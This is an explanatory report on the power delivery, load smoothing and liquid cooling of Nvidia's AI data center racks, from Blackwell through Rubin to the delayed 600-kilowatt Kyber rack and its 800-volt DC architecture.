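### Rack power by generation

Jensen Huang announced in March 2025 that Nvidia's Kyber racks would draw 600 kilowatts. Blackwell racks drew about 120 kilowatts at the time, according to Walton's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. Data Center Dynamics reported that Huang said he was showing the plan so early because customers have to arrange land and power two to three years ahead.

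Operators can partly choose how much power a rack uses. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a Blackwell package from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its power by 17 per cent and its speed by 5 per cent. Using the saved power to run more packages would let the whole cluster do 9 per cent more work. Meta set aside 49 kilowatts for a rack of 36 packages, although its components could draw 72 kilowatts if they all peaked together. Scaled to 72 packages, those figures become 98 and 144 kilowatts, compared with the usual 120.

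Nvidia has not published a power figure for the Rubin rack. Spheron, a cloud vendor, traces the common estimates of 190 and 230 kilowatts to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, so the similar range from 2CRSi may not be independent evidence. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* is better evidence for Nesov's 225 kilowatts, because Supermicro builds these racks and sizes their cooling for 227 kilowatts each.

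Rubin Ultra's power draw is less certain. Nvidia gave no power figure when it displayed a revised Kyber rack in March 2026. If a Kyber rack, with its 576 dies, used as much power per die as a Rubin rack does, it would draw 900 kilowatts. To stay at 600 kilowatts, it would have to use a third less power per die.

The clearest recent guide is *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper on power equipment by Huntington and Tu. It lists the maximum power each generation of equipment can deliver to a rack, not the power the rack will use.

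| Equipment | Most it can deliver to one rack | Voltage inside the rack |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 145 kW | 54 V |
| Second generation, for Rubin | 330 kW | 54 V |
| Third generation, fully liquid-cooled | 570 kW | 54 V |
| Fourth generation, planned | About 1 MW | 800 V |

Other companies expect similar growth. At a 2025 conference, Google presented a power design for racks of up to 1 megawatt, developed with Meta and Microsoft. Converge Digest reported that AI racks were expected to pass 500 kilowatts before the end of the decade. These are plans for supply equipment, so they don't show how much power any competing rack will draw.

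### Why the chips share a cabinet

The same chips would be easier to power and cool if they were spread over several cabinets. Nvidia packs them together because its fast NVLink connections use copper, and a signal in copper weakens with distance, more quickly at higher data rates. All the packages in a scale-up domain therefore have to sit close together, and a larger domain needs more chips in the same small space. Between the H100's generation and Blackwell, power per package rose by 75 per cent, but rack power density rose 3.4-fold, mostly because the domain grew to 72 packages.

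The physical limit is the length of the copper cable, which can reach the next cabinet. Meta splits its 72-package Blackwell domain between two racks of 36, joined by copper. The split made room for twice the usual network bandwidth per package and let Meta install the system in a building with no liquid cooling of its own. Optical links, as in the eight-rack NVL576, reach much further but need extra parts to turn electrical signals into light and back. A 600-kilowatt cabinet therefore results from wanting a very large domain on copper, and a developer who accepts smaller domains or pays for optical links can do without one.

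### Why 54 volts becomes difficult

The current follows from dividing power by voltage:

600,000 watts ÷ 54 volts = 11,100 amperes

600,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 750 amperes

The power a conductor loses as heat is its resistance multiplied by the square of the current, so dividing the current by 14.8 divides the heat by about 220. A conductor with a resistance of one ten-thousandth of an ohm would produce 12 kilowatts of heat at 11,100 amperes and 56 watts at 750 amperes.

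Compared with a 120-kilowatt Blackwell rack, a 600-kilowatt rack at 54 volts would put five times the current through its busbar and produce 25 times the heat there. Designers can add copper to reduce the heat or use liquid to remove it. In May 2025 Nvidia argued that 54-volt distribution begins to reach physical limits above 200 kilowatts. It estimated that a 1-megawatt rack at that voltage would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and that its power shelves would fill 64 rack units, or about 2.8 metres of height, leaving no room for the chips.

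A year later, Nvidia's own roadmap extended 54-volt power to 570-kilowatt racks. Liquid cooling lets a busbar of practical size carry the current, and power shelves are becoming denser. Huntington and Tu expect the shelves in separate power cabinets to reach 55 kilowatts per rack unit. At that density, 1 megawatt of conversion would take up 18 units instead of 64. The square law still holds, but the 200-kilowatt limit came mostly from the equipment available in 2025.

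The main difficulty with copper busbars is fitting them and their cooling into a cabinet already full of chips. The amount of copper is a smaller problem. At 200 kilograms per megawatt, a 1-gigawatt site would need 200 tonnes for its rack busbars. Even at $20 a kilogram, that would cost $4 million, a tiny part of a project that costs tens of billions.

### The 800-volt design

In the full design, large converters at the edge of the site or hall turn the utility's AC into 800-volt DC, which busbars carry along the rows and into the racks. Kyber was to deliver the 800 volts to each compute tray, where a single converter beside the chip would divide the voltage by 64, to about 12 volts. A last stage would then lower it to the chip's operating voltage. The design eliminates the 415-volt equipment and the power shelves.

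The 220-fold reduction in heat applies only inside the rack, where 800 volts replaces 54. Along the hall, 800 volts DC replaces 415 volts AC, and the gain is much smaller. Nvidia said in May 2025 that the same conductor could carry 85 per cent more power, and later that year it said 157 per cent. Counting only live wires gives 67 per cent, because each of the two DC wires carries 400 watts per ampere and each of the three AC wires carries 240. The larger figures presumably depend on how Nvidia counts the other wires. Nvidia also expects the whole power chain to be up to 5 per cent more efficient. On a 2-gigawatt site, that would free up to 100 megawatts, enough for about 440 more Rubin racks.

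Operators can adopt 800 volts in stages. The first is a power rack, a cabinet of converters beside the compute racks that delivers up to about 660 kilowatts. It takes AC from the existing supply, so the building needs no rewiring. It can feed two compute racks and has room for backup batteries. The second is a power center at the end of a row, which supplies up to 2 megawatts through an overhead busbar. The third is a power block of about 4.8 megawatts, which serves part of a hall from outside it.

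Production was only beginning in late 2026. Huntington and Tu scheduled the power rack for the third quarter of 2026 and the power center for the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* still described the power rack as due in the second half of the year and counted more than 80 companies building equipment to the shared specification. Later power blocks are to use solid-state transformers, which replace most of the iron and copper of an ordinary transformer with fast electronic switches. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of solid-state transformers around 2029. Most models on sale handle about 15,000 volts, but many large AI sites receive power at 34,500 volts.

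The first power racks also bring few of the savings. The compute racks they feed still run on 54 volts inside, so the electricity is converted from AC to 800 volts DC and then down to 54, one conversion more than today. These power racks mainly give suppliers and operators practice with 800 volts and move bulky equipment out of the compute rack. In 2025, Nvidia planned to start full-scale production of 800-volt data centers together with Kyber in 2027. Kyber has since been delayed, and the default supply for Rubin remains AC at 480 volts, so late 800-volt equipment would not by itself delay a training run in 2028.

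Google, Meta and Microsoft started with a different version called Mount Diablo, which uses one conductor at plus 400 volts and another at minus 400. According to xpu.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V*, few other companies adopted it. Google and Microsoft now work with Nvidia on a common 800-volt specification, so suppliers are less likely to have to build two incompatible product lines.

### Direct-current safety

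Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put out an electric arc when a connector comes loose or a breaker opens. Direct current doesn't fall to zero, so an arc can keep burning. Nvidia's connectors therefore have an interlock. An upstream switch turns on the power only after the plug has locked into place, and turns it off before the plug can come out.

Stopping a fault requires a fast breaker. The first cables each carry 125 amperes, or 100 kilowatts, and mechanical breakers can take about 20 milliseconds to interrupt that current. Solid-state breakers interrupt it electronically in under a millisecond. Nvidia is developing a 1,250-ampere solid-state breaker, enough for 1 megawatt, for racks that run on 800 volts throughout. It will probably need liquid cooling. Huntington and Tu also list four ways of connecting the system to earth but had not yet chosen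 one.

All of this looks physically possible, since electric cars and solar farms already use DC at 800 volts or more, and much of the remaining work is certification. Manufacturers can already certify the power rack under existing rules for computer equipment. Distributing DC through a whole hall also requires agreed methods for calculating arc hazards and local inspectors who know how to check the installation. The safety organisation UL Solutions and the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data center hardware, plan to review dozens of standards for cables, busbars, breakers and other equipment to find gaps.

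### Load swings in training

A steady 600 kilowatts would be fairly simple to supply, but a training cluster's draw fluctuates. All the chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, then compute again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that computing takes much more power than communicating, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls together. In an ordinary data center, the power demands of thousands of unrelated jobs average out.

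In an example from Jensen and colleagues, a 50,000-chip run draws 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate. The change takes milliseconds and can recur every few seconds. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need 1.4 to 2.8 minutes to follow one 28-megawatt swing. Nvidia says a rack's power draw typically ranges from 30 to 100 per cent of its maximum. Across 2 gigawatts of racks, that would be a swing of 1.4 gigawatts.

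When demand changes faster than generators can follow, the grid's voltage and frequency drift from their normal values, which can damage equipment. Repeated changes are also dangerous because a turbine and its generator share a long steel shaft that twists slightly under load and has natural frequencies. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that sudden steps in demand can make the shaft vibrate at these frequencies and endanger the machine.

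A data center that stops drawing power abruptly can also cause problems for the grid. Texas's grid operator has found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data center load at once could destabilise the state's whole grid, according to Jensen and colleagues. One training system of the size projected for 2028 would draw about that much. Some operators also limit how fast a large customer may change its demand. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 10 megawatts a minute for Alberta and 60 for Denmark.

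Heavy generators are physically limited in how fast they can respond, but operators have several ways to keep the data center's power swings from reaching them.

### Smoothing the swings

Meta's engineers used software, adding a program that runs continuously on every chip and performs meaningless multiplications whenever the training job leaves the arithmetic circuits idle. It can draw up to about 800 watts per package, or 66 megawatts across the cluster. The program times its own instructions and reduces its own work when they slow down, because a slowdown means the training job is using the same circuits. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses completely on a cluster that filled the site and slowed the training job by less than 3 per cent. At that rate, a 120-day run would take less than four days longer.

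Jensen and colleagues object that such methods waste energy and leave the grid exposed if the software fails. They also say that rack sensors can take up to a second to detect a change, which is too late to smooth it. Meta's engineers had the same problem and avoided it by leaving the program on permanently. The wasted energy adds to the electricity bill, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a site can hold, because the site must already have enough supply for its peak.

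Hardware can smooth the rack's power draw while wasting less energy. Capacitors release energy almost instantly but store little. Each converter in Nvidia's first power rack stores 1,200 joules, so a shelf of six could supply its full 110 kilowatts for about 65 milliseconds. That is enough to cover a brief pause for communication, but not one that lasts several seconds.

Batteries cover the longer gaps. Suppose a 600-kilowatt rack drops to 180 and the operator wants the grid to see a smooth decline over 30 seconds. The battery has to absorb:

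½ × 420 kilowatts × 30 seconds = 6.3 million joules, or 1.75 kilowatt-hours

This is a small amount of energy, but the battery must absorb it at up to 420 kilowatts. Jensen and colleagues built a rack-level prototype that combines a battery with a filter of capacitors and coils. It spread millisecond changes in power over 30 seconds or more without modifying the training software. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, so a Kyber rack would need 60 times its capacity. Frequent charging also wears batteries out.

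A complete stop is much harder to cover with batteries. If 2 gigawatts of racks went idle under Denmark's limit, the site would have to spread its 1.4-gigawatt fall over 23 minutes, and batteries would have to absorb about 270 megawatt-hours. Alberta's limit would require about 1,600 megawatt-hours. A cheaper option is to keep the chips drawing power after the job ends. Nvidia has built controls into its Blackwell systems that set a minimum power, limit how fast it can change, and delay the drop when a job stops. These controls work only while the chips have power, so if a fault cuts off the whole site, the grid loses the load at once.

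Sites that run many jobs can also stagger them. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds, so that one job's power peaks fall during another's pauses. This needs no extra storage and adds almost no delay, but it can't help a single run that uses every chip on the site, because those chips have to pause together.

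## How is the heat removed?

Nearly all the electricity a rack draws turns into heat. Air cannot carry 600 kilowatts out of one cabinet, but a flow of about 14 litres of water a second can, and today's cold plates can remove the heat from each chip. The harder problems are in the building, where pipes and pumps may be too small for such racks and hot weather may require chillers.

### Water and air compared

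The flow a rack needs follows from one equation:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms a kilogram by one degree, about 4,190 joules for water and 1,005 for air. If the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through the rack:

600,000 watts ÷ (4,190 × 10) = 14.3 kilograms a second, or about 14 litres

A cubic metre of air weighs only 1.2 kilograms. With a 15-degree rise:

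600,000 watts ÷ (1,005 × 15 × 1.2) = 33 cubic metres a second

| Rack | Power | Water, 10-degree rise | Air, 15-degree rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense air-cooled rack | 20 kW | 0.5 litres a second | 1.1 cubic metres a second |
| Blackwell | 120 kW | 2.9 litres a second | 6.6 cubic metres a second |
| Rubin | 225 kW | 5.4 litres a second | 12 cubic metres a second |
| Kyber as first planned | 600 kW | 14 litres a second | 33 cubic metres a second |

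Air would have to move at 90 kilometres an hour to carry 33 cubic metres a second through the front of a cabinet 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres tall, even if the servers blocked none of the opening. The hall could not supply that much air either. According to *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021), a white paper from ASHRAE, the engineering society that sets the main cooling guidelines, the best halls deliver about 0.9 cubic metres a second through one floor tile. That removes 16 kilowatts of heat, so a 600-kilowatt rack would need the air from 37 tiles.

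Air also takes more power to move than liquid, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. ASHRAE found that fans used less than 2 per cent of the power in many servers of the 2010s but 10 to 20 per cent in some of the densest later ones. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) estimate that the rack-side pumps in an advanced liquid system need at most 1 per cent of the power. *Data Center Liquid Cooling*, a set of research-laboratory notes, puts the practical limit for most air cooling at about 20 kilowatts a rack and calls for liquid cooling above 30 kilowatts.

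Blackwell racks use both liquid and air. In *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In*, Zhou (2026) reports that liquid removes 115 of the 132 kilowatts in the version sold by the server maker HPE, and air removes the other 17. At the same share, air would have to remove 77 kilowatts from a 600-kilowatt rack, which is far too much. Rubin racks therefore have no fans. In the first Kyber prototype, Lockwood saw copper heat pipes packed around even the storage drives and optical transceivers to carry their heat to the liquid.

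### From the chip to the outdoor air

The heat first passes into a cold plate, a metal block with fins and narrow channels that sits on the chip package while coolant flows through it. How hot the chip gets depends on the plate's thermal resistance:

thermal resistance = (case temperature − coolant temperature) ÷ chip power

Case temperature is measured on top of the package. If the case temperature of a 1,200-watt Blackwell package had to stay below 80 °C, the cold plate's thermal resistance could be at most 0.042 degrees per watt with coolant at 30 °C. With coolant at 45 °C, the limit would be about 30 per cent lower, at 0.029 degrees per watt.

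For this reason, ASHRAE expected in 2021 that supply water would have to get colder as chips grew more powerful, with the usual limit falling from 45 °C to 32 °C and then to 27 °C. Nvidia has so far avoided the need for colder water. Zhang and colleagues credit Rubin's cold plates, which have very fine channels. Larger packages probably also helped by spreading the heat. The forecast may still prove right for later chips. Vertiv, a maker of cooling equipment, wrote a paper with Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Meta and Samsung that proposes 30 °C coolant as a lasting standard. A company that builds without chillers today therefore takes the risk that its next racks will need colder coolant.

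The coolant flows from the cold plates to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There it passes its heat through thin metal walls to a separate loop of facility water. Keeping the loops separate protects the cold plates' narrow channels from contaminants in the building's water. Nvidia's layout for Rubin supplies facility water at 41 °C to the distribution unit and coolant at 45 °C to the rack. The coolant, three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, leaves the chips at about 55 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The calculation above uses the same 10-degree rise, but glycol lowers the coolant's specific heat, so the real flow is a few per cent higher.

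A pipe carrying 14 litres of water a second at 2 metres a second must be about 9.5 centimetres wide, and each rack needs one for supply and another for return. Water moves faster through narrower pipes. The pressure needed to push it rises roughly with the square of its speed, and the pumping power with the cube. Too much pressure can damage the computers. In May 2026 an ASHRAE committee advised engineers to model the pressure throughout the system, including while they fill the pipes and connect or disconnect racks.

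StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* describes warnings about glycol, trapped air and welding. The wrong glycol mix changes how the coolant flows and how much heat it carries. Trapped air reduces cooling and speeds up corrosion. It may appear only weeks after start-up, once a heavy load has warmed the loop enough to drive it out of the liquid. Welding damages the protective film on stainless steel, and even one part left untreated can endanger the whole system. Iron from the steel gets into the coolant and fouls the cold plates, whose fine channels make warm coolant possible but are easy to block.

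Coolant can leak wherever it passes a joint. Nvidia has removed the hoses inside Rubin's trays, which leaves fewer places where leaks can start, and it fits its racks with drip trays to catch any that occur. Each rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, and the floor must also support the pipes and the water in them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers notes that designers usually lay the main pipes in a loop, so that water can reach the racks by another route if one section fails.

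Operators have much less time to respond to a pump failure than to a failed air conditioner. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a 2025 call for research, says that air-cooled servers could usually run without cooling for at least a minute, and often several. Liquid-cooled servers at full load slowed down about 30 seconds after the flow stopped, in tests on servers of no more than 160 watts. If a 600-kilowatt rack has 200 litres of water circulating and the facility water stops, the loop warms by 0.7 degrees a second, or 10 degrees in 14 seconds. In 2024 ASHRAE advised adding thermal inertia, according to Data Center Dynamics. A 2,000-litre tank would extend those 14 seconds to more than two minutes. Liquid-cooled sites also need battery backup for their pumps, which data centers often leave out, a habit from air cooling. In a training run, the other racks would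 have to wait for the one that slowed down.

### Running without chillers

In the last step, the facility water releases its heat outdoors, which it can do directly only if the surroundings are cooler than the water. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans, so it can't cool the water below the air temperature. An evaporative tower sprays water over the pipes and can cool them further, especially in dry air, but the evaporated water is lost. When neither is enough, the site has to run chillers, which are refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity.

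Warmer supply water therefore lets a site do without chillers in hotter weather. Zhang and colleagues simulated 57 cities in 19 climate zones to find the lowest coolant temperature at the rack that would let each zone run without chillers for 99.5 per cent of the year (all but 44 hours). With evaporative towers 33 °C was enough, and with dry coolers 49 °C, in every city except Abu Dhabi, which needed one degree more in each case.

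Nvidia's coolant temperature of 45 °C is slightly below the 49 °C threshold. Zhang and colleagues find that dry coolers supplying 45 °C coolant would meet the 99.5 per cent standard on 77 per cent of the world's land. At 40 °C the figure is 71 per cent, so the last few degrees matter mostly in the hottest regions. Companies want to build in some of these regions. SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* gives Arizona as an example of a place that will still need chillers. Zhang and colleagues' simulation uses weather from typical years, which a heat wave could exceed.

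In the simulation, liquid cooling used 25 to 56 per cent less energy than air cooling at typical temperatures. At the best sites, with very efficient electrical equipment, the whole facility would draw 1.07 to 1.08 times the power of its computers, close to the 1.08 used for the sites in earlier sections. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) models a mid-sized data center whose backup power supply loses 6 per cent of its electricity. Warm-water cooling lowered that data center's ratio of total power to computer power from 1.43 to 1.25 and eliminated on-site water use.

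At a large site, small reductions in the ratio free up a lot of power. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the ratio with dry coolers ranged from 1.071 to 1.191 across all climates and coolant temperatures. A 2-gigawatt site at the low end could run about 190 megawatts more computers than one at the high end, or roughly 840 more Rubin racks (11 per cent). Nvidia claims that raising the coolant from 35 to 45 °C alone can make room for up to 10 per cent more racks. That looks high for most climates if it compares yearly averages. But a site must reserve enough power to run its chillers on the hottest day, which is more than they use on average. An operator can give that whole reserve to racks only if the site never needs the chillers or the chips slow down when the weather is too hot.

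Warmer coolant can raise total energy use, because transistors leak more current as they heat up and the chips then draw more power for the same work. Using measurements from current GPUs, Zhang and colleagues calculated the coolant temperature at which computers and cooling together used the least energy. With evaporative towers, that temperature was 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. They do not know whether Rubin has the same problem at 45 °C. That figure is an upper limit, and an operator with dry coolers can run the coolant cooler whenever the weather allows.

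### Water use

With towers that spray whenever the air is above freezing, Zhang and colleagues find a median water loss of 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, and a range from 0.4 in cold climates to 2.6 in hot, dry ones. Nvidia's figure for conventional towers, 2.6 million gallons a year per megawatt, works out at 1.1 litres, so the two estimates agree well. For a four-month training run on 2 gigawatts of computers, the median gives:

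2,000,000 kilowatts × 2,880 hours × 1.2 litres = 7 billion litres

Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 1.3 billion litres of water in 2021, 29 per cent of the city's water. A training run of this size with ordinary cooling towers could therefore be very hard to supply with water in a dry region.

Operators can avoid most of this water use. If the towers spray only when the air is above 30 °C, median water use falls to 0.026 litres per kilowatt-hour, and the same run needs about 150 million litres. Dry coolers need no water, and in about three-quarters of the simulated cases they also used slightly less energy than towers, whose spray pumps run continuously in the model. Where the air is cool enough, saving water takes little or no extra electricity.

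Nvidia says its reference design uses no cooling water, except for perhaps 1 per cent of the year, when sites in some climates might need chillers. Andrew Chien, who directs a research center on efficient computing, told Fortune (2026) that zero water use is unrealistic, though he expects liquid cooling to greatly reduce water use. He also said the systems are expensive and that 30 °C is the usual standard today. Neither Nvidia's claim nor Chien's covers the water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

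Nvidia estimates the combined energy and water savings at over $4 million a year for a 50-megawatt site. Under Epoch AI's cost model, a site of that size costs about $425 million a year, so the savings are about 1 per cent. Where electricity is scarce, the extra racks that the saved power could run are worth much more than the lower bills.

### Boiling, immersion and channels in the chip

Ko and colleagues put the heat from AI chips at up to 106 watts per square centimetre. Rubin's figure is probably somewhat higher. If its packages take the same share of the rack's power as Blackwell's, each produces about 2.2 kilowatts. Each package has two dies of roughly 8 square centimetres each, so that is about 140 watts per square centimetre. This slightly overstates the average across the dies, since some of the heat comes from the memory stacks, but parts of each die will be much hotter than the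 rest.

Laboratory methods can remove far more heat. Microfluidic cooling sends liquid through tiny channels very close to the circuits, in some designs cut into the chip itself. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment that removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre with plain water, about 20 times the estimate for Rubin, using less than 1 watt of pumping power per square centimetre. In another experiment, liquid sprayed onto a 3D-printed surface removed 44 watts per square centimetre for each degree of temperature difference. At Rubin's estimated heat, that surface would be only about 3 degrees warmer than the liquid. However, it measured 1 square centimetre, and cooling a full package evenly for years is harder.

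In two-phase cooling, the liquid boils on the hot surface and condenses elsewhere. Boiling a kilogram of water absorbs about 54 times as much heat as warming it by 10 degrees, so far less liquid has to circulate. Commercial systems use fluids that don't conduct electricity. These absorb less heat than water when they boil, but a leak is less likely to cause a short circuit. The technology is still being standardised. The Open Compute Project has published its first specification for the fluids used in two-phase cold plates. ZutaCore, which sells such systems, calls the specification a starting point.

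Immersion cooling puts whole servers into a tank of non-conducting fluid. It captures nearly all the heat, but technicians may need a crane to lift out a server, and the fluid can affect the hardware's warranty. ASHRAE adds that powerful chips can produce more heat than the fluid removes through natural circulation, so the tank needs pumps or a boiling fluid. Ko and colleagues conclude that cost and the difficulty of refitting existing halls limit the use of immersion, while cold plates have become the standard for AI racks.

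None of these methods is necessary for a 600-kilowatt rack. A Kyber rack at that power would draw about 1 kilowatt per die, compared with 1.6 for Rubin, so its heat would be no more concentrated at the chip. The newer methods could be more useful in hot climates. Zhang and colleagues report a claim by the cooling company Frore Systems that its cold plates let Blackwell chips run on 53 °C coolant. If independent tests confirm this, dry coolers would be enough in every city the researchers simulated, including Abu Dhabi.

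### Converting a hall built for 120-kilowatt racks

In halls already designed for liquid cooling, the amount of liquid Rubin needs is a bigger problem than its temperature. Nvidia promises the owners of these halls "a seamless transition" to Rubin, and it is right about temperature, because a rack that accepts 45 °C coolant can also run on cooler water, as long as the pipes stay warm enough to avoid condensation.

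A hall with 12 megawatts of power can support 100 Blackwell racks, 53 Rubin racks or 20 Kyber racks of 600 kilowatts. The total heat is about the same in each case, and so is the load on the outdoor coolers. But if the hall was designed for HPE's split between liquid and air, its liquid loop can carry only 87 per cent of the heat, enough for 46 Rubin racks. To use the remaining power, the owner has to enlarge the loop. Each of the newer racks also needs a larger supply of liquid. A branch pipe for a Blackwell rack carries less than 3 litres a second, and a Kyber rack needs five times that.

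Halls with no water near the racks are harder to convert, and some operators rent out space under contracts that forbid water there. ASHRAE suggests liquid-to-air heat exchangers as a stopgap. Coolant carries heat from the chips to a radiator, which releases it into the hall. This can work at moderate density, as in Meta's two-cabinet Blackwell system. It doesn't help much with 600-kilowatt racks, because the hall's air handlers still have to move 33 cubic metres of air a second for each rack.

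Few public figures exist for the cost of a conversion, but the cost of a new building gives a rough upper limit. At Abilene, buildings and power equipment cost about $12.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for 12 megawatts. Fifty-three racks would cost $212 million at Blackwell's price of $4 million each, and Rubin racks probably cost more. Even a complete rebuild would cost less than the computers inside. The delay would matter more, because a new data center usually takes one to two years and the chips would age in the meantime. An owner who can't refit the pipes quickly would do better to keep the old hall for Blackwell racks and put the Rubin racks elsewhere.

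Meta is the clearest documented case of cooling disrupting construction. *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company wrote off $1.34 billion of data center work in late 2022 to redesign for the heat of AI hardware. The year before, ASHRAE had recommended that every new data center leave room for liquid cooling. Meta's original buildings were designed for much cooler machines, so the case is weak evidence about moving from 120 to 600 kilowatts, but it does show how expensive it is to discover a cooling problem during construction.

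Shortages of cooling parts could also cause delays. In November, Stevens (2026) reported in *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* that denser racks were changing the supply chain down to the assembly of hoses, and that suppliers needed to build more capacity than forecasts called for. Hoses and pumps are far easier to make than advanced chips, so a shortage would probably delay individual sites by months rather than limit the whole industry for years.

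## Why did the Kyber rack slip, and what does that change?

SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that Kyber, which Nvidia had planned for late 2027, would not ship until 2028 because the circuit board that connects its chips is very hard to make. Nvidia disputes the delay. If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest training runs of 2028 will lose little compute, because Nvidia can sell its chips in Oberon racks instead. The effect will be greater on very large models, which will be slower and more expensive to run because the scale-up domain will stay at 72 packages.

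### The schedule and the dispute

Jensen Huang announced Kyber in March 2025. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Unveils Development On ‘Kyber’ Rack-Scale Generation* shows an Nvidia slide that schedules the rack for the second half of 2027. Huang presented a revised version in March 2026. It had 36 compute blades with four packages each, according to Patel and colleagues, while the first prototype had 72 blades with two each.

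SemiAnalysis wrote on X on 5 July 2026 that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). The first racks had been due in the second half of 2027, so a delay that long would move them to the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

The next day, an Nvidia representative told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact", but did not say whether that meant the original schedule or a revised one. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports a more direct denial that Kyber could slip to 2028. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). On 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track".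 Huang had resigned five days earlier, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

SemiAnalysis is the only source for the reported delay, and the many news stories about it are not independent confirmation. But none of these statements from Nvidia repeats the 2027 date, which would have been the simplest way to settle the matter. Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing that Nvidia announced in November, is weak, indirect evidence of a delay. It uses NVLink 7, the same generation of links as Kyber, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) gives its arrival as 2028. A delay to 2028 therefore looks more likely than not.

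### A circuit board in place of cables

Kyber replaces the thousands of copper cables in an Oberon rack with a rigid circuit board called a midplane, which stands between the compute blades at the front and the switch blades at the back. Every link between two packages in the rack runs through a midplane. Patel and colleagues describe two of these boards per rack and 72 pairs of wires per package, each pair carrying 200 gigabits a second in both directions at once:

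144 packages × 72 pairs = 10,368 pairs

Tom's Hardware reports that a version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them, which fits this total if each wire counts separately. Kyber still uses some cables because the switch chips sit too far from the midplane for ordinary circuit-board traces to carry the signal.

Trade analyses that Tom's Hardware cites describe a 78-layer board of nearly a square metre, made by bonding three 26-layer sections. The gaps between copper tracks are 25 micrometres or less. The tracks' impedance, which is their opposition to a rapidly changing signal, has to stay within 5 per cent of its target, because part of the signal reflects back wherever the impedance changes.

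By comparison, a modern high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. A defect in an inner layer can make the whole board useless, so the losses multiply with every layer. If each layer had a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the share of good boards would be:

20 layers: 0.99²⁰ = 82 per cent

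78 layers: 0.99⁷⁸ = 46 per cent

The 99 per cent is only an example, since no manufacturer has published its failure rate. Testing the three sections before bonding them would save some boards, though the bonding can also go wrong. The layer count is also uncertain, because the article on Kessel gives 156 layers for Kyber. That is exactly twice 78, so that figure may cover both midplanes.

Nvidia can make at least a few of these boards, since Huang held one up on stage in March 2026. The difficulty is making thousands of them reliably. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes SemiAnalysis describing the midplane as "challenging from a manufacturability standpoint".

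Smaller midplanes may arrive first. According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX is developing Kessel, a rack of 72 Rubin packages around an 84-layer board. In December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a satellite system designed with SpaceX that also has 72 Rubin packages and that Nvidia describes as "cableless". MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* gives 2027 for its launch. Kyber Galaxy is separate from the delayed 144-package Kyber rack.

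### The substitutes

Nvidia's fallback, NVL72x2, would have joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper links to form a 144-package domain. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia dropped it because large cloud customers objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". Customers have accepted paired racks before. Meta runs a 72-package Blackwell domain across two cabinets, and SemiAnalysis reported during Blackwell's launch that Nvidia was concentrating its scarce chips on the single 72-package rack and a version split across two racks of 36. Customers may therefore have objected more to the back-to-back layout, which could make the rear of each rack hard to reach, than to linked cabinets in general.

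The other way to build a larger domain is the NVL576, which links eight Oberon racks optically. An early Blackwell prototype used plug-in optical modules, which Patel and colleagues say had made an earlier design of this kind too expensive. Nvidia's answer is co-packaged optics, which puts the parts that convert electrical signals to light in the same package as the switch chip. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect a production-ready NVLink switch with co-packaged optics before the Feynman generation. Coinlive, a news site that relayed a later SemiAnalysis forecast, attributes the slow progress to faulty optical connections, difficult integration and cost.

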